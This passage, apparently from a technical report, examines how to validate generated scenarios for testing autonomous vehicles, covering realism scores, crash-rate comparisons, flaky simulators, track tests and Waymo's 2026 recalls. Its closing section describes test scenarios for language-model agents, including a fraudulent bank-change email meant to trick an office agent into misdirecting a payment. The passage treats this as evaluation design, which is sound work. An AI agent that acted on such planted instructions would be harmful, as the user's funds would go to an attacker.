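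Most validation begins by choosing a feature, such as speed, and asking whether it has the same distribution in the generated traffic as in the recordings. A common measure is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. It compares the two distributions P and Q with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

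Suppose researchers sort lane changes by duration. One generator gets the proportions of ordinary durations slightly wrong. Another gets them almost exactly right, but one in a hundred of its lane changes takes less than a second, which no ordinary car can manage.

| | Under 1 s | 1 to 4 s | Over 4 s | Divergence from the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| First generator | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.0073 |
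| Second generator | 1% | 59% | 40% | 0.0050 |

The second generator scores better. When the impossible share is small, the divergence is roughly half that share, so one impossible lane change in 10,000 adds only 0.00005. The Hellinger distance, √(½ Σ(√P − √Q)²), does no better here, at 0.071 for both generators.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q‖P) would be infinite for the second generator, because the recordings contain no lane changes that short. But it would also be infinite for a generator that produced a real manoeuvre the recordings happened to miss. Averaging P and Q keeps the divergence finite but makes it much less sensitive to rare faults.

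### The Sim Agents realism score

The best-known distribution check is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for traffic models. In the paper of the same name, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) define realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. Each scene has only one recorded future, so they estimate how probable that future is under the model's simulations.

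1. The model receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic, and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users.
2. For each road user, the software measures features such as speed and distance to the nearest object, and sorts the simulated values of each feature into a histogram.
3. It looks up what share of the simulated values falls into the same bin as each recorded value, and takes the geometric mean of these shares over time.
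4. It combines the features in a weighted average.

For feature j, with recorded values x₁ to x_T and simulated shares p_j, the calculation is

m_j = exp[(1/T) Σ log p_j(x_t)], and the score is Σ w_j m_j

If the recorded speed falls into a bin with 30% of the simulated speeds at one moment and a bin with 10% at the next, the speed component for those two moments is √(0.3 × 0.1), or 0.17.

Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) list the current weights in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. Collisions and leaving the road count for 0.25 each, and distance to the nearest object and time to collision for 0.10 each. The other six features count for 0.05 each: speed, acceleration, turning rate, change in turning rate, distance to the road edge, and running a red light.

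Even recorded driving doesn't score 1. The histogram pools all moments of a run, so the speeds of a car that accelerates are spread over several bins. As a result, 32 exact copies of the recording still give each speed a share below 1. Montali and colleagues obtained 0.722 for recorded driving under the 2023 rules. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists a score of 0.833 for recorded driving beside results from the 2025 leaderboard. That figure comes from a 2024 paper, and the rules changed again in 2025, so it is only an approximate ceiling for the models in the table below.

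Waymo held no formal competition in 2026, but its leaderboards remain active, according to its *Challenges* page. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports its highest result for its own model, which predicts future laser scans before it generates movements.

| Model | Motion | Interaction | Map | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every road user keeps its speed and direction | 0.225 | 0.433 | 0.454 | 0.3985 |
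| SMART, an earlier model on which several others build | 0.485 | 0.809 | 0.915 | 0.7814 |
| RLFTSim | 0.493 | 0.813 | 0.918 | 0.7857 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.494 | 0.811 | 0.920 | 0.7858 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.492 | 0.815 | 0.918 | 0.7864 |
| AutoWorld | 0.493 | 0.814 | 0.919 | 0.7865 |
| Recorded driving (approximate) | 0.557 | 0.858 | 0.959 | 0.8330 |

The score reliably identifies bad models. Straight-line motion scores far below every learned model. The score also shows that the learned models differ most from recorded driving in how road users move. It is much less useful for ranking the best four models, whose scores are within 0.0008 of one another.

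Developers also trained some of these models on the score. Pei and colleagues used it as the reward for SMART-R1, and Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, rewarded each simulation for its contribution to the score. Once developers train on a measure, a high value is weaker evidence of anything beyond the measure. Lu and colleagues saw this with their own measure when they tried to steer the speed of simulated road users. An early version of their model got an excellent result by stopping 76% of them. They recommend reading such measures alongside simple physical checks, like the number of stopped vehicles.

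The recordings are also an imperfect standard. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the paths in 5,000 recorded scenes contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Nearly all the collisions must be labelling errors, because the recordings show ordinary driving. Cornelisse then scored a driver that repeated every recorded movement but never collided or left the road. It received only 0.72, which would have ranked it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. A model can therefore raise its score by reproducing artifacts in the data.

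The score also doesn't reflect how often a road user collides within one simulation. On scenes without labelling errors, exact copies of the recordings scored 0.82. When Cornelisse added one collision to each of the 32 versions, the score fell to 0.57. Adding a collision at every moment of a single version hardly changed the score.

### Why a good average says little about the tail

Suppose each scene contains one simulated car, and in one scene in every thousand, a faulty generator makes the car crash in one of that scene's 32 versions. The collision component for that scene falls from 1 to 31/32, which lowers the scene's score by 0.25/32, or 0.008. The average over all scenes falls by 0.000008, a hundredth of the gap between the first and fourth models in the table.

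Yet the fault is serious, because one false crash in 32,000 eight-second runs is one every 71 hours of driving. At 30 miles per hour, that is one every 2,100 miles, about 250 times the rate of reported crashes in Kalra and Paddock's figures.

The test recordings contain too few crashes to correct this. They consist of about 45,000 eight-second scenes, or 100 hours, and some scenes overlap. At the same speed and the same national rate, a driver has about a 1 in 175 chance of a reported crash in 100 hours. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset has few examples from the tail. They also noticed that several entrants designed their models to avoid collisions, which could amount to "trimming the tail of the distribution", since some real drivers are distracted. Some of these methods discarded simulated futures that contained a collision, including collisions caused by the tested car,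 which made that car look safer than it was.

Other results show that average realism and safety are only loosely connected. *AutoWorld* also reports tests on nuPlan, where realism is measured as the distance between simulated and recorded accelerations and jerks. AutoWorld had the smallest distance of seven models, 0.266, and the lowest collision rate, 8.1%. The other six had collision rates between 24% and 37%. Even the lowest of these rates is far higher than on any real road. When Pourkeshavarz and colleagues steered one road user towards the tested car, it hit the car in 41.8% of cases, but the realism distance was only 0.274.

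A model can score higher on realism and still drive worse. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a traffic model that imitates recordings with one that learned mostly by driving against copies of itself. The imitator had the higher Sim Agents score, 0.755 against 0.725, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its journeys.

Two features of the Sim Agents rules hide further faults. First, the official score covers only selected road users, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a second check of everything that moves. Second, entrants supply the model that drives the tested car. An evaluator will use an unfamiliar driving program instead, and the surrounding traffic may respond badly to it. When Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tried two outside programs, the share of AutoWorld's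 movements that were physically feasible fell from 95% to 89% with one and 88% with the other. A distribution check is therefore more informative if the evaluator runs it with the tested system in the simulation.

### Comparing simulated crashes with real ones

A more direct check of the tail is to compare the crashes themselves. A simulator with ordinary-looking traffic may produce none. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a respectable Sim Agents score of 0.653, under the 2024 rules, for SUMO, a widely used simulator whose vehicles follow simple rules. But *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) describes five million runs in SUMO without an accident, which would have given an evaluator an estimated accident rate of zero. The same driving model had 276 accidents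 in five million runs among traffic based on recorded behaviour.

The most thorough comparison comes from Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*. They built a traffic model called NeuralNDE for a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded the traffic, and police reports from 2016 to 2020 provided the types and severity of the crashes.

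NeuralNDE moves the traffic forward in steps of 0.4 seconds.

1. A neural network predicts a distribution of actions for every vehicle, based on how all of them have moved so far.
2. A second component, the conflict critic, checks whether the chosen actions would lead to a collision.
3. If they would, it lets the dangerous behaviour go ahead with a certain probability.
4. Otherwise, another network changes the actions to resolve the conflict.

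Without the last three steps, the vehicles would crash far too often, because the first network learned almost entirely from uneventful driving.

Yan and colleagues simulated about 15,000 hours of traffic. The simulated vehicles crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 times at the real roundabout. The mix of crash types and the distribution of injuries also closely matched the police reports. For near misses, the simulation produced distributions close to the real ones for distances between vehicles below 10 metres and for post-encroachment time, which is the delay between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it.

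The crash rate is the least convincing of these results, because Yan and colleagues adjusted the probability in the third step until the crash rate and the mix of crash types fitted the real figures. The model can reproduce those figures, but the match doesn't test a prediction. The near-miss results are better evidence, since the researchers don't list them among the figures they fitted, although the model did learn from traffic at the same roundabout. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a later simulator with the same limitation, because its developers adjusted the rates of human error to match five years of Michigan crash data, including where the crashes happened.

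An evaluator could avoid the circularity by fitting the model to the first three years of crashes and predicting the last two. That leaves fewer crashes for each purpose, and the number of recorded crashes is already the main constraint. If crashes happen independently, a count of k crashes fixes their rate to within about 1.96/√k, with 95% confidence. Volunteers' cars in two American studies recorded these numbers of events:

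| Recorded events | Number | Margin of error on their rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in the 100-Car study | 68 | 24% |
| Near-crashes in the 100-Car study | 760 | 7% |
| Near-crashes in SHRP2 | about 7,000 | 2% |

The first two counts are from *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022), and the third is from *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024), which reports that SHRP2 covers 34.5 million miles of driving.

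NeuralNDE's crash rate differs from the real one by 3%, but confirming agreement that close would take about 4,300 recorded crashes. Even a roundabout with 100 crashes a year would have only 500 in five years, enough to measure its crash rate to within 9%. Measuring the rate of a single crash type at the same precision takes more data. If one type accounts for a twentieth of all crashes, measuring its rate to within 20% takes about 1,900 crashes in total.

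Few places have enough crashes to make this comparison. It was possible at the Ann Arbor roundabout because the roundabout has roughly a hundred times as many crashes per mile as the average American road. On a quiet country road, an evaluator would have to pool data from many similar places and assume that drivers behave alike in all of them. Near misses are easier to collect, but a simulator that gets them right may still be wrong about how many turn into crashes.

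Matching totals can also hide artifacts. Suppose real drivers at a junction cause 100 crashes by failing to give way. If a simulator produces 60 such crashes and 40 in which a car swerves impossibly fast into another car's side, it still has the right crash rate. If police would classify both kinds as side impacts, it also has the right mix of crash types. Yan and colleagues guard against this by comparing three simulated crashes with videos of real ones, and the pairs look alike. But the researchers chose the examples, and three crashes are too few to represent 15,000 hours.

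### People and models as judges

Someone who watches a replay may notice things that don't show up in the totals. The main obstacle is time. Ahmadi and colleagues cite earlier work in which ranking one traffic simulation could take a person more than 40 seconds. At 40 seconds each, one person would need about 111 hours to rank 10,000 simulations.

Researchers therefore tend to show people a small sample and report an average. The thirty drivers who rated ScenGE's scenarios gave them 4.77 out of 5 for plausibility. Such an average is good evidence that most of the sample looks sensible, but, as with an average realism score, a few absurd scenarios barely lower it. If one scenario in fifty is absurd and gets a 1 while the others get 4.85, the average is still 4.77.

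One check is to have a language model read every scenario. In *Reality Bites* (2024), Wu, Lu and colleagues asked three language models whether driving scenarios were realistic. They took 64 realistic scenarios from a public collection and made small changes to produce another 512 that should also count as realistic. GPT-3.5 gave the most consistent answers, and the road and the weather affected how consistent each model was. The models are now old, but a more lasting limitation is that every scenario was supposed to be realistic, so a model that always answered "realistic" would have had a perfect result. Researchers would have to include scenarios with artifacts to measure whether a model can detect them.

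The best evidence on how well automatic checks agree with people comes from image tests. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2023), Riccio and Tonella examined five programs that generate test images for neural networks. An image is invalid if it is no longer the kind of input the network is meant to handle, as when a handwritten digit is distorted into a scribble. Riccio and Tonella ran two automatic validators on the images and recruited 220 people to judge them.

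The automatic validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people in 78% of cases. They did worse on images with rich detail. Some valid images also no longer matched their original label, such as a 4 distorted into a readable 9. A network that classifies it as a 9 is right, but the test counts this as a failure. Something similar can happen in driving tests, when a generator changes a scenario so much that stopping becomes the correct response but the test still counts it as a fault.

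An agreement rate of 78% can be only slightly better than chance, depending on the mix of inputs. If two judges each accept 84% of a collection at random, they will agree on 73% of it. A validator that is right 78% of the time is also a poor filter when impossible scenarios are uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scenarios are impossible, and the validator is equally accurate on both kinds. It rejects 39 of the 50, but also 209 of the 950 possible ones, so about five out of six rejected scenarios could have happened. An evaluator can use such a validator to decide which scenarios a person should review first, but shouldn't let it delete them.

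Human reviewers also make mistakes. They will easily spot a car driving sideways but may not notice that a loaded lorry is accelerating too quickly. If they have never seen anyone enter a motorway by the exit ramp, they may wrongly call it unrealistic. Reviewers do best when the replay includes figures for acceleration and engine power, and when they have to say what is wrong instead of giving a score.

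### What regulators ask for

Regulators ask a broader question: whether a manufacturer's simulations are good enough to count as evidence. Song and colleagues note that the European Union's rules for approving automated vehicles require manufacturers to validate any simulation tools they use. The requirement is in Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in 2022. It sets out five properties that make a simulation credible:

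- *capability*, or what the simulation can do and what risks come with relying on it;
- *accuracy*, or how well it reproduces measured data;
- *correctness*, or whether its data and algorithms are sound;
- *usability*, or what training and experience its users need;
- *fitness for purpose*, or whether it suits the driving system and the conditions under assessment.

The manufacturer has to document the models and their assumptions, check the software for errors, compare simulation results with physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. The United Nations' guidelines for validating automated driving use the same framework. The UN regulation on lane-keeping systems has a shorter provision, which requires a manufacturer that relies on simulation to show what the tool covers, that it is valid for the scenario in question, and that its results correlate with physical tests.

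These rules catch faults that realism scores miss. Comparing the simulator with a test track will show whether the simulated car stops in 40 metres where the real one needs 50. Because manufacturers must justify each use, they also can't validate a simulator on dry motorways and then cite its results for icy junctions.

But the rules mainly concern the simulator, and a generated scenario can be impossible even in an accurate one. The simulator may compute the tested car's braking perfectly while another car follows a path that would need more grip than any tyre has. Physical tests also cover mostly mild events, because nobody will stage a high-speed crash with people on board. The European rules set no single numerical standard of accuracy. The manufacturer proposes how accurate a simulation should be, and the authority has to decide whether that is enough for rare events.

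### Combining the checks

The faults need different checks. Evaluators should first apply the checks that work on one scenario at a time, because a distribution check can show that a batch is faulty but not which scenarios to remove.

| Fault | Checks that catch it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible movement | Limits on each vehicle's acceleration, turning and engine power at every moment; track tests of the simulator; a person's review of the failures that matter most | Movements within limits that are too loose for the vehicle |
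| Behaviour that no real person shows | Distribution checks for common behaviour; crash and near-miss records kept out of the fitting for rare behaviour; review by people | Behaviour too rare for any record to confirm or rule out |
| No way to avoid the crash | Several strong reference drivers, or a search for an escape; a calculation of the braking and steering required | Cases where no driver escaped but a better one might have |

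Version C of the cut-in, with the half-second lane change, fails the first check, which needs no traffic data. Version B, with the 5-metre gap, passes that check and may well match recorded behaviour, so its problem can be found only by using the check in the third row.

The second row will always leave some scenarios undecided. Suppose a generated driver stops on a motorway and reverses to reach a missed exit. The movement is physically possible and the tested car can avoid a crash, but the evaluator's recordings may contain no example. Deleting the scenario would treat missing data as proof that nobody drives this way. The evaluator can keep it, mark it as unconfirmed, and leave it out of the crash rate until recordings show how often it happens.

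## Do failures found in simulation happen on real roads?

A scenario can pass every check of realism and still give a misleading result, because the simulator must also calculate what happens after the tested car responds, and it can get this wrong. Song and colleagues distinguish tests in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, and note that evaluators typically run scenario-based tests in simulation. A failure found in simulation is a prediction that the car would fail in the same situation on a real road, and researchers have checked only some of these predictions.

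### Collisions caused by log replay

Log replay produces false alarms. Suppose a recording shows one car passing a junction at 20 metres per second and another following 15 metres behind at the same speed. The evaluator puts the tested system in control of the front car.

1. A pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The recorded driver carried on, but the tested car slows by 2 metres per second squared for three seconds and then continues at 14 metres per second.
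2. The replayed car behind stays at 20 metres per second. After three seconds it has gained 9 metres, which leaves a gap of 6.
3. It is now closing at 6 metres per second, so it hits the tested car one second later.

A real driver who reacted after one second and braked just as hard would have lost 6 metres of the gap and stayed 9 metres behind. Even if the tested car doesn't brake and only drives 1 metre per second slower than the recorded car, the replayed car will hit it after 15 seconds, the length of a standard run in the nuPlan driving benchmark.

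Log replay can also hide faults. Suppose a driver in the recording slowed down to let the original car merge. The replayed car will slow down just as much if the tested car merges without checking for traffic, so a dangerous merge looks safe. Rahmani and colleagues point out that earlier surveys neglected the requirement that simulated traffic should still behave plausibly when someone intervenes and the scene departs from the recording.

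Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran driving programs on the nuPlan benchmark with two kinds of traffic. In one set of runs, the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and in the other they followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead. The benchmark's score, out of 100, combines collisions, progress, comfort and other measures.

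| What controls the tested car | Score in replayed traffic | Score in reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded human's path | 94 | 80 |
| The Intelligent Driver Model | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, a stronger rule-based program | 93 | 92 |

The recorded human drive scored 14 points lower when the other vehicles began to react, although the drive had really happened. This is probably because the tested car kept to its recorded path and couldn't react when the vehicles around it moved differently. Mixing recorded and simulated movements is therefore risky whether the recording controls the tested car or the other vehicles.

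Each of the two driving programs scored almost the same in both kinds of traffic, which suggests that log replay does less harm on average than the worked example implies. But similar averages can come from different failures. PDM-Closed may have lost points in different scenes under log replay than it did when traffic reacted, and an engineer looking for faults needs to know which ones.

Reactive traffic also has weaknesses. In *Waymax*, a paper on a simulator built for Waymo's driving data, Gulino, Fu and colleagues (2023) found that programs trained by reinforcement learning can overfit to the simulated road users. For example, a program may learn that other cars always brake for it.

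### Crashes that were someone else's fault

nuPlan's scores are also less sensitive to log replay because its rules take blame into account. A collision counts against the tested car if that car runs into something ahead, or if it touches a vehicle beside it while straddling two lanes. The rules generally excuse it when another vehicle hits it from behind.

Evaluators who count every collision can end up recording other people's mistakes, such as those of the pedestrians who walked into the car in Koren and colleagues' experiment. But excluding every collision that was someone else's fault can hide the tested car's own failures. If the car brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind hits it, the driver behind may be legally at fault, even though the braking caused the crash. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) found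 that rear-end collisions were the most common type in the state's early reports. An evaluator who deletes every simulated impact from behind would therefore delete a kind of crash that automated cars have on real roads.

In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2023) let the same driving program control several cars in each scenario instead of using scripted drivers. If two of these cars collide, at least one copy of the program has probably made a mistake. They found 123 violations in Apollo, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu, and traced them to eight categories of bug. The method cannot test how well Apollo handles human drivers, who make mistakes that Apollo doesn't.

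The four standards for a fair test help little with this problem, as the replayed rear-end collision at the junction shows. An adversarial search rewards that collision like any other. The collision also counts as avoidable, because the tested car could have kept its speed. The path of the car behind came from a real driver, so a check of that path alone finds nothing wrong. Weighting by probability can correct the error only if the weight includes the chance that the driver behind fails to brake. Log replay makes the collision certain. If real drivers fail to brake in one such case out of 1,000, the collision's contribution to the estimated crash rate is a thousand times too large.

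### When the same test gives different results

The result of a simulated test may depend on the simulator, even if everyone agrees on the scenario and on who is to blame. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Abdessalem and colleagues (2021) tested a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, using an evolutionary search to look for dangerous encounters. The search worked in both and revealed several weaknesses in the system.

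However, when the researchers ran the same scenarios in both simulators, different safety violations occurred, and the cars and pedestrians moved differently. The scene was deliberately minimal, so complicated traffic can't explain the differences. Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator and choosing test goals that depend less on a simulator's internal workings.

*Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) proposes reporting a failure only if two simulators agree on it. In tests of a lane-keeping program, the pair predicted failures better than either simulator alone. But those failures came from a third simulation, a detailed copy of a small physical car, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the pair predicts failures on real roads.

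The rule's value depends on whether the simulators have different faults. Suppose a search in one simulator returns 80 real failures and 80 artifacts, and a second simulator reproduces 80% of the real failures but only 10% of the artifacts. The evaluator keeps 64 real failures and 8 artifacts, which raises the share of real ones from 50% to 89% but discards 16 real failures. But if both simulators use log replay, both will produce the rear-end collision at the junction, and the second result will be no evidence that the collision could happen on a real road.

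The same test can also give different results from one run to the next in a single simulator. Engineers call such a test *flaky*. One cause is timing. The simulator and the driving program often run as separate processes, and a busy computer may deliver a camera image 0.05 seconds later in one run than in the next. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in that time.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2024) found that flaky tests were common across two open-source simulators and five test set-ups, and could significantly change the results of randomised searches. They also trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run. In three set-ups, the classifiers reached F1 scores of 85%, 82% and 96%. An F1 score falls when a classifier misses flaky tests or raises false alarms.

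A search makes flakiness worse because it keeps the runs that went badly. Suppose a program tries 100 variants of a harmless cut-in, and timing errors cause a crash in 5% of runs. The chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The search will report the variant that crashed, but the car will get through 19 out of 20 repeats of that test.

Repeating a test is therefore an easy first check, but a failure that doesn't recur every time may still be real. Results also varied when the ScenGE team repeated two of its scenarios with a real vehicle. Outcomes differed in 42% of all possible pairs of runs for the hidden pedestrian scenario and 51% for the scooter scenario. These outcomes weren't simulated, so some of the variation comes from the vehicle and its surroundings.

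For this reason, evaluators should report a scenario's crash rate over repeated runs instead of a single verdict. Weighted estimates can then use each scenario's crash probability in place of a 1 or 0. The estimate will still be wrong if the variation comes from an overloaded computer rather than from something that would happen on a road. A single run without a collision is enough to prove that a scenario is survivable in the simulator.

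### Replaying simulated failures with real vehicles

The most direct test is to stage simulated scenarios in the real world. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a real car running Apollo and a simulated copy of a test track in California. They searched in simulation for dangerous encounters with a pedestrian, then selected both safe and unsafe cases from the simulations and ran them on the track with a dummy pedestrian.

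On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe. So the simulator was clearly better than chance at picking useful track tests. But the 62.5% figure is imprecise if the sample was small. If it came from five cases out of eight, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 91%.

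Despite the second figure, most of the real failures could still be among the scenarios that the simulator marks as safe. Suppose the same rates applied to 10,000 generated scenarios, of which the simulator marked 100 as unsafe. About 63 of those would be real failures, as would about 660 of the 9,900 marked as safe. The true number of missed failures would probably be lower, because most scenarios in a large collection are far less dangerous than a case worth staging on a track. Nobody can estimate that number without also re-creating a sample of the scenarios marked as safe.

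*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2022) compared a small physical car with its digital twin, a simulation built to match it closely. Both cars received ordinary camera images and images with accidental or deliberate distortions. Important differences remained between the two. For some kinds of test, the simulated result carried over to the physical car. For others, the driving program's uncertainty in simulation helped predict what the physical car would do. This suggests that how often simulated failures also happen in the real world depends on the kind of failure, so evaluators have to measure it for each kind.

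The track tests of dense reinforcement learning used a real car among simulated vehicles, so they tested the car's movements but not whether real drivers would behave like the simulated ones. Every track test has a similar limitation. Engineers can stage version B of the cut-in with a soft dummy vehicle, and if the tested car hits it, they know that the scenario is physically possible and that the car fails in it. They don't learn whether drivers on real motorways cut in with a gap of 5 metres, because they control the dummy's path. An ordinary car couldn't perform version C, the half-second lane change, but a light dummy on a fast platform might, and the test would then reproduce the artifact.

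### Waymo's recalls in 2026

A test programme can also miss a danger that is then discovered on real roads. Waymo recalled its driving software several times in 2026 over ordinary hazards, such as water on the road and lanes closed for construction. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, publishes the recall reports that manufacturers must file, so these accounts are Waymo's own.

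| Recall | Waymo's report | Vehicles | Events described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads (26E026) | 6 May | 3,791 | 1 |
| Freeway construction zones (26E035) | 12 June, amended 2 July | 3,871 | 13 |
| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 19 November | 4,488 | 11 |

The vehicle numbers cover every car with the affected software, and only a few of those cars misbehaved.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the flood recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo temporarily restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

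The car had detected the water, so its decision to continue was at least partly at fault. A generated flood like the one in Waymo's world-model announcement would test that decision only if the scene included a faster road and the evaluator counted continuing as a failure.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events covered by the construction-zone recall. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes the second group to software that put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

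NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) confirms that Waymo first reported the defect on 12 June. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in one.

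*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software so that the cars would encounter such lanes less often. Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Starting 11 November, California barred Waymo from its freeways. The state had found earlier corrective measures insufficient, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere and was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall.

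The closed-lane events in the November recall show that an ordinary hazard can lead to a rare failure. None of them caused a collision or an injury. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's fleet drives about 22 million miles in 40 days, so 11 events amount to about one every two million miles on all roads. By the rule behind Kalra and Paddock's figures, a test fleet would have to drive about six million miles for a 95% chance of encountering one. The true distance is probably longer, because several cars entered closed lanes on the same day and the events are therefore not independent.

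### What the recalls leave open

The public documents don't show whether Waymo's simulations missed these hazards. The flood and construction-zone reports don't mention simulation, and the field for the cause of the defect is blank in both. Waymo may never have simulated the situations, which would call for a broader generator. It may have simulated them inaccurately, so that the car passed, which would call for a better simulator. Or the car may have failed in simulation, and engineers then judged the scenario unrealistic or the failure minor, which would call for a less strict filter.

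The reports also list only the faults that reached the road. If simulation caught 500 faults before release and missed three, it worked well, but outsiders don't know either number.

The school-bus recall of December 2025 provides stronger evidence about Waymo's testing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. Waymo deployed a fix after what it called successful validation, yet most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Whatever the validation consisted of, it didn't predict how the cars would behave around real buses.

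In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written in June, the safety engineer Philip Koopman counted the construction zones as the third problem, after the floods and the school buses, in which a quick fix led to further incidents and a recall. The November events fit this pattern, but they don't show whether the fixes failed because of poor simulation, hurried engineering or something else.

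The hazards themselves reveal gaps in all four standards, whatever Waymo did internally:

- A search guided by time to collision has no reason to send the tested car into an empty closed lane. With nothing ahead to hit, the time to collision is infinite and the situation looks perfectly safe.
- A weighted estimate of the crash rate gives these events no weight if they end without a crash, and none at all if the generator leaves out cones and water.
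- The requirement that a scenario can be survived would admit all of these hazards, since a car can stop before the water or stay out of the lane. It gives no help in thinking of them.
- A model trained on real traffic may have learned from many recordings of roadworks. But models like STRIVE's generate only the paths of road users, and the dangerous objects here were signs, cones and standing water.

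The other recall of 19 November is closer to the kind of event evaluators use generators for. A Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction, something temporarily blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. An engineer could easily write a test for a hidden officer once someone had thought of that situation.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A convincing transfer study would start with a random sample of simulated scenarios, including ones that the car passed. A track team would stage each scenario several times without knowing the simulated result. The team would need about 96 failed scenarios to estimate the share of failures that recur on the track, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. It would need a similar number of passed scenarios to estimate how often the simulator misses a danger. A large developer could stage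 that many scenarios, though crashes at motorway speed would still require dummies and an empty car.

Track tests can't show what happens in real traffic. To find out, before each software release a developer could give a regulator a list of the failures it had found in simulation. After every serious incident on the road, the regulator could check whether the list contained a similar failure. The developer would also search its archive for the closest simulated scenario and disclose whether the car had passed it, failed it or never encountered it. For the flooded road in April, a one-sentence disclosure in the recall report would have shown which of the three explanations was correct.

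## Generated scenarios for language-model agents

Evaluators often have language models write the emails, files and tool replies that a language-model agent encounters in a test. Physics sets no useful limit on this material, so evaluators need another way to decide which events are impossible.

### What "impossible" means without physics

Suppose an office agent has to pay a supplier's invoice, and a fraudulent email says the supplier has changed banks. Three versions of this test resemble the three versions of the cut-in.

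| Version | What the agent finds | What an evaluator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| A | The contract in a shared folder gives the old account and a phone number | Does the agent check before paying? |
| B | The attacker has altered the contract too, and nobody answers the agent's questions | Could any agent discover the fraud? |
| C | The payment tool confirms a transfer from an account that it has just reported as empty, with no overdraft | Could real software give both answers? |

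Version C breaks a rule of the software. We can call such a scenario impossible if no sequence of events in the real system could have produced everything the agent sees. Bank software that works correctly would never confirm that payment, but real software has bugs and delays. A mail server may confirm that it has deleted a message but still list it a few seconds later, because its copies of the mailbox have not synchronised. Real records also contradict each other. A contract dated a year before the supplier existed may be forged or contain a typing mistake. An evaluator who deleted every contradiction would also delete situations that agents have to handle.

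Strange user behavior is even harder to rule out. It would be odd for someone to give a new agent every password in the company and tell it that nobody will check its work, but people may do this. As with odd driving, one reliable log would prove that it happens, while finding no such logs would only limit how often it could happen.

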